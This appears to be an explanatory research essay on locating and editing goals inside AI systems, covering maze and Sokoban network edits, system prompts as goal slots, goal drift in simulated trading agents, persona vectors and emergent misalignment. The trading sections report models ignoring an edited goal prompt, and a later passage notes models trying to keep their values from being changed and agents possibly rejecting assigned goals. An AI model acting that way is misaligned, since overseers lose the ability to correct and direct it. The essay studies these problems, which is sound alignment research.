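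The post lists some observations that would count against its view. For example, increasingly capable models might keep their literal training targets even when their concepts change greatly, or self-modifying systems might protect the goals they started with and not drift towards seeking more options.

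## Trained networks in which a small change redirects behaviour

Researchers can test for a separable goal in a trained network by changing a few of the numbers inside it and watching what it does. If a small change reliably redirects its behaviour, they may have found something like a goal element.

In 2022 John Wentworth proposed using this method to control AI systems. His post *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* supposes that we have excellent interpretability tools, which are methods for working out what the parts of a network do. It then gives three steps:

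1. Find the AI's own concept of whatever we want it to aim at, such as its user's intentions.
2. Find the process inside the AI that searches for ways to achieve things.
3. Rewire that search, or set its input, so that it aims at the concept.

### What the network must contain

For a small change to redirect its behaviour, a network needs a search that can serve many different targets, a target that is separate from the search, and a concept of the desired outcome. In the three-action agent, these are the planner, the utility table and the column for each place. A trained network might lack any of them.

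Wentworth thinks whoever specifies the target would probably have to write it in the AI's internal language, because the right concept might not already exist there. They would also have to repeat the replacement during training, while the search was still forming. He does not think the method is robust enough for a superintelligence, since a slightly wrong target could be disastrous and a change in the AI's concepts could break even a good one. But the method would remove the inner alignment problem, the risk that a system's own target differs from the one its trainers intended.

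One commenter doubted that the AI systems we care about will contain such a search. A system that can perform 10¹⁵ calculations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, but the harder part would be coming up with those ten. If it came up with them for the old target, a new target would only change which of the ten it picks.

Wentworth answered that instead of trying everything, good search methods use heuristics, which are rough estimates of where to look first. He added that some heuristics work for any target. The two discussed A\*, a standard method for finding routes, which first explores the squares where the distance travelled plus the estimated distance remaining is smallest.

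Suppose a program using A\* starts in the middle of a corridor, with 50 squares on each side, and its goal is the right-hand end. If we move the goal to the left-hand end but keep the old distance estimates, the program explores everything on the right before it tries the left. It still reaches the goal, but it examines 101 squares instead of 51, and in a maze with many branches the delay could be enormous. A program that estimates the straight-line distance to its current goal would avoid this problem.

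Another commenter thought most trained systems would be more like the first program. The chess program Stockfish combines a search with heuristics that only help it win. If its goal were changed to keeping as many pawns as possible, its tables of solved endgames would be useless. A third replied that systems this specialised won't be the generally intelligent ones that pose most of the danger, and that a retargeted AI could pursue its new goal inefficiently but well enough.

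People seem to have a search that accepts many targets. Wentworth listed tasks from a colleague's job, such as finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. He thinks someone with good enough tools could lock a person's search onto a single target, though the result would be quite unlike a human, since most people act out of habit most of the time. The first commenter expected this to fail.

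Wentworth and the commenter came closer to agreeing about which search to change. A search can call itself on smaller problems. For example, someone who wants an orchard may first search for a spade. Retargeting that search would only change which tool they get. Wentworth therefore wants to retarget the outermost search and let it go on setting its own subproblems. The commenter found this design plausible, but still expected search to play a smaller part in real systems.

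### The maze and the cheese

Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a network with 3.5 million adjustable numbers to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere after training, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. From three distances, such as the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, they correctly predicted its choice 82.4% of the time. The network tended to go for nearby cheese. In this it resembles the agent that wanted the pond when it heard frogs and the orchard when it smelled fruit.

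Mini and colleagues then looked for the part of the network that tracked the cheese's position. As the network processes a picture of the maze, it computes numbers called activations, which change with the picture, while its weights stay fixed. About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids of 16 × 16 numbers, called channels, or 32,768 numbers in all. By moving the cheese and looking at the channels, they found 11 in which the high values moved with it.

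To check whether the 11 channels carried only the cheese's position, they replaced the channels' values with values from a different maze. If the channels carried nothing else, the replacement should matter only when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze. Across 200 mazes, the network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place and in 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels mostly track the cheese but also carry other information. A broader comparison, over every open square of 30 mazes, gave a weaker result. The replacement changed the probabilities of the network's moves by 1.26% on average when the second maze had its cheese in a random place, and by 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place.

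The most striking edit changed a single activation. Mini and colleagues set one number in one channel to 5.5, at the point corresponding to some other square, and the agent often walked towards that square and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this worked, they took the cheese out and aimed the agent at each square in turn. For a direct path of n moves, they multiplied the probabilities of the n moves and took the nth root:

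(p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n).

In 13 × 13 mazes, this score averaged 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11 edited. On a path of ten moves, a score of 0.647 gives the agent a 1.3% chance of making every move correctly, and 0.695 gives it a 2.6% chance. The agent can also reach the end of the path after a detour, so these percentages understate how often it gets there.

Putting real cheese on the square worked better than any of the edits, so parts of the network outside the 11 edited channels must also respond to the cheese. The edits also worked less well the further the square was from the route to the top right corner, so the network still tended to head for that corner.

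The edited activation does well on some of the criteria for a goal element. Changing it changes where the agent goes, it is one number out of 32,768, and it corresponds to a square on a map, which a specifier can easily understand. But it is not comprehensive, because the rest of the network often overrides it.

There is also some doubt about whether the 11 edited channels are part of a goal. They indicate where the cheese is, so the edit may only have given the network a false belief, as swapping rows in the three-action agent's world model did. The network can't correct such a belief by learning, because its weights no longer change.

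Another experiment supports the same conclusion. Mini and colleagues computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activations without cheese in the maze from its activations with cheese. When they subtracted this vector from the network's activations, the agent became much less likely to go to the cheese and often behaved as if the cheese were hidden. Adding the vector changed little. With a similar vector for the corner, adding it drew the agent to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away. If these vectors were like entries in a utility table, one would expect adding and subtracting each one to have opposite effects.

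### Plans in a Sokoban player

The maze network might get to the cheese without planning a route. Researchers have found much better evidence of an internal search in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned to play Sokoban from rewards alone, without an explicit world model or planner built in. The theorems on world models establish what one could reconstruct from a capable agent's choices, but not whether the agent uses a model to plan. Bush and colleagues examined the network's internal workings to find out whether it did.

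Bush and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the network's activations at each square of the board. One probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto the square, if at all, and another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Both did far better than probes given only the board. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Making the network wait five steps before its first move made the routes more accurate.

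A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so the researchers also edited the plan. They built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They added the pattern that means "never" at the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the right direction at the start of the long route. An edit counted as a success only if the network solved the level by the long route. They tried this on 200 levels of each type, in each of the network's three layers, and compared the results with edits that used random patterns of similar size.

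| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route, random pattern | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random pattern | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Some random patterns worked far better than others, but the real ones worked better on average in every layer.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, analysed another network of the same design and found that they could read its plan without probes. The network has 96 channels, and 59 of them hold parts of the plan. For example, a high value at a square in a "right" channel means that a box there will go right. When they erased the values that these 59 channels carried over from the previous step, the share of levels that the network solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels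 reduced it by 10.5%. To compare groups of equal size, they also erased a random 37 of the 59, which reduced it by 41.3%.

Taufeeque and colleagues also described how the network plans. It starts a route at each box and another at each target, and its weights extend both, a few squares at a time, until they meet. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along a route and erase it so that another can take its place. If two routes for the same box compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. They found similar machinery in four more networks trained from different random starting points. They also used what they had learned to improve the original network. It had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 level when they multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4.

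Of the experiments with trained networks discussed here, this one does best on knowability, because Taufeeque and colleagues can explain from the weights why editing a channel changes the plan. They tested the edits on 10,000 moves. Changing the channels that hold the routes of the player and the boxes made the player take a different action 88.1% of the time, and changing the channels that collect the next action did so 99.7% of the time.

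But neither group's edits gave the network a new goal. In Bush and colleagues' experiment, the network still pushed every box onto a target, but by a longer route. The edits changed intermediate effects but not the ultimate one, a solved level. Changing the next action is even further from changing the goal, since someone can change any robot's next action by pushing its arm.

Taufeeque and colleagues describe their network as a *mesa-optimiser*, a trained system that pursues goals through reasoning of its own. It seems to have the search that Wentworth's plan requires, but it is less clear whether that search could serve another goal, because its weights are specific to walls, boxes and pushes. Eight channels record the positions of targets, boxes and the player. Editing them might change where the network pushes boxes, much as editing the maze network changed where it went. Making the network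 keep boxes off the targets would take a different kind of change.

The network's preference for short routes has no separate location. The network learned it because each step in training reduced its reward by 0.1, but the values in the plan channels don't depend on a route's length. The network takes the shorter route because that route joins up first. If each route grows by one square per round from both ends, a six-square route is complete after three rounds and a ten-square route after five, by which time the network has already chosen the shorter one. To reverse this preference, a specifier would have to change how the search runs.

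### Prompts as goal slots

Many AI agents now run on language models, networks trained to continue text. Whoever deploys one usually begins with a system prompt, a text describing the model's job. The prompt is literally a goal slot, because one can replace "maximise profits" with "minimise emissions" without changing the weights. It is also short and written in a language the specifier speaks. Whether it is comprehensive, or other influences gradually take over, remains to be tested.

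Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift with a simulated investment firm. The system prompt told a model to manage a portfolio either for profit or for low emissions, and each stock served only one of these goals. During the simulation, the model received news and emails that favoured the other goal but never ordered it to switch. The researchers compared the share of its budget that it invested in stocks serving its assigned goal with the share it invested in them without this pressure. If the share fell from 80% to 60%, the goal drift was 0.2.

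When the prompt only stated the goal, the four models' drift after 30 rounds ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 if the goal was low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 if it was profit. Adding a few sentences, such as one calling the goal the model's "one and only goal", greatly reduced drift. The emails worked best when they appealed to helpfulness or harm avoidance, for instance by describing the needs of a pension fund. Developers train models to respond to such appeals, so the prompt conflicted with dispositions in the weights.

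In a harder test, the models had to pursue profit for a while as a means to an end, then return to cutting emissions. The longer the first phase lasted, the more they drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought no wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 rounds and more than 90,000 tokens (short pieces of text), though it sometimes failed to sell all the old stocks. All the models were more likely to keep stocks they should have sold than to buy new ones they shouldn't.

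Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause. When they replaced the first phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the prompt was not the main cause. When they replaced the model's earlier replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. They concluded that the models were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, but called this evidence only suggestive.

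Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the simulation with newer models, up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They measured drift at each moment as

0.5 − 0.5 · (money in right stocks − money in wrong stocks) / total budget.

If the model has invested everything, this is the fraction invested in the wrong stocks. Under the original pressure, the newer models hardly drifted in 30 rounds. But when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, several continued in the same direction, although the system prompt still stated the original goal. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the trading tests.

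Menon and colleagues tested the slot most directly by changing the goal in it. After a model had pursued profit for 15 rounds, they edited its system prompt to ask for low emissions and let it continue for ten more. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently carried on pursuing profit despite the new prompt, while the version of Claude that reasons before it answers usually switched.

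How a model ranked its instructions also did not predict whether it would hold to the prompt. In another test, where the user's message contradicted the system prompt, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 followed the system prompt every time. The Gemini models mostly followed the user, although they had obeyed the edited prompt without difficulty. Qwen3 followed the system prompt better than the Gemini models did, but it was among the models most prone to drift.

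This probably happens because a language model processes the prompt, the emails and its own past moves as one long text. A specifier writes only the first part, and the rest can also direct what the model does. The strength of the effect depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room where models had to rank patients, most of the newer models recovered from a bad start.

*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026) explains that drift is hard to catch because it builds up from actions that each look plausible. The paper's remedy is a second agent, trained to notice drift and correct it while the first one works. The second agent would then be part of what keeps the goal in force, like the gardener who checked the three-action agent's table every evening.

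Drift is a failure to keep following a goal, but a capable agent might also decide to reject its goal. Seth Herd has argued that such an agent may reason about whether its assigned goal is really its own. If it concluded that the goal wasn't, the prompt could stop determining what the agent did, even though the prompt hadn't changed. The trading simulations don't test this. Arike and colleagues point out that they studied only goals given in prompts, and that models may also have goals from training, since some have tried to keep their values from being changed when no prompt told them to.

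### Traits and narrow training

Other methods change a language model's general character. Chen and colleagues introduced *persona vectors* in 2025, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how they work. An automatic procedure takes a plain description of a trait and produces one set of responses that show it and another set that don't. The vector is the difference between the average activations in the two sets. If a certain activation averages 3 in the first set and 1 in the second, the vector's entry for it is 2. Adding α times the vector to the model's activations as it runs strengthens the trait if α is positive and weakens it if α is negative. One can also use the vector to monitor how strongly the model is showing the trait, without steering it. Later researchers made ten such vectors, one for each end of the five standard dimensions of personality, and found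 that they could combine the vectors.

A persona vector meets several of Benson-Tilsen's criteria. It is a single direction, it changes behaviour, and a specifier can ask for it in words. But it influences how an agent acts more than what the agent brings about, because a trait leaves most outcomes open. A very agreeable agent might plant an orchard or dig a pond, depending on who asked.

Narrow training can also change a model's character unintentionally. Betley and colleagues (2025) reported that further training, or fine-tuning, on a narrow task such as writing insecure code could make a model behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. They called this *emergent misalignment*. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven, varying from question to question.

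They varied the fine-tuning schedule, looking for a model that had learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example. They also compared the model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The activations had shifted in similar directions for the narrow task and for the unrelated questions. The activations that a question produced before fine-tuning helped predict how badly the model would answer it afterwards.

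This small change to the goal-making process altered many dispositions at once, which filling a goal slot would not do. The other changes depended partly on what was already in the model. Narrow training can therefore redirect a model strongly, but it is a poor way to choose the new direction unless the specifier can predict the side effects.

### Whether the changes last

Ultimate effects are the ones that last, but most of these experiments were short. In the maze, the edited value has to be present every time the network chooses a move, because the network recomputes the cheese's position from each new picture. In Sokoban, Bush and colleagues had to repeat, at every step, the part of their edit that blocked the short route. The change lasted because the experimenters kept making it, so they were part of its supporting structure.

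The prompt stays in place without upkeep, and Arike and colleagues tracked it for more than 100,000 tokens. They note that agents already do engineering work that takes millions of tokens. Fine-tuning lasts longest without upkeep because it changes the weights, but further training can change them again.

None of the maze, Sokoban or trading experiments required a network to translate its goal into new concepts. The 40 × 40 board was bigger but still made of walls and boxes, and the trading agents chose between the same two kinds of stock throughout. De Blanc's corridor agent faced a harder problem in this respect, because it had to decide what "the rightmost square" meant when it learned of a fifth square.

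The networks in these experiments couldn't rewrite their own weights or prompts either. When a goal changed during a run, the experimenters had changed it or written the change into the instructions. One could let a trading agent edit its own system prompt, run it for several thousand quarters, and check whether the prompt still contained the goal and whether the agent still followed it.
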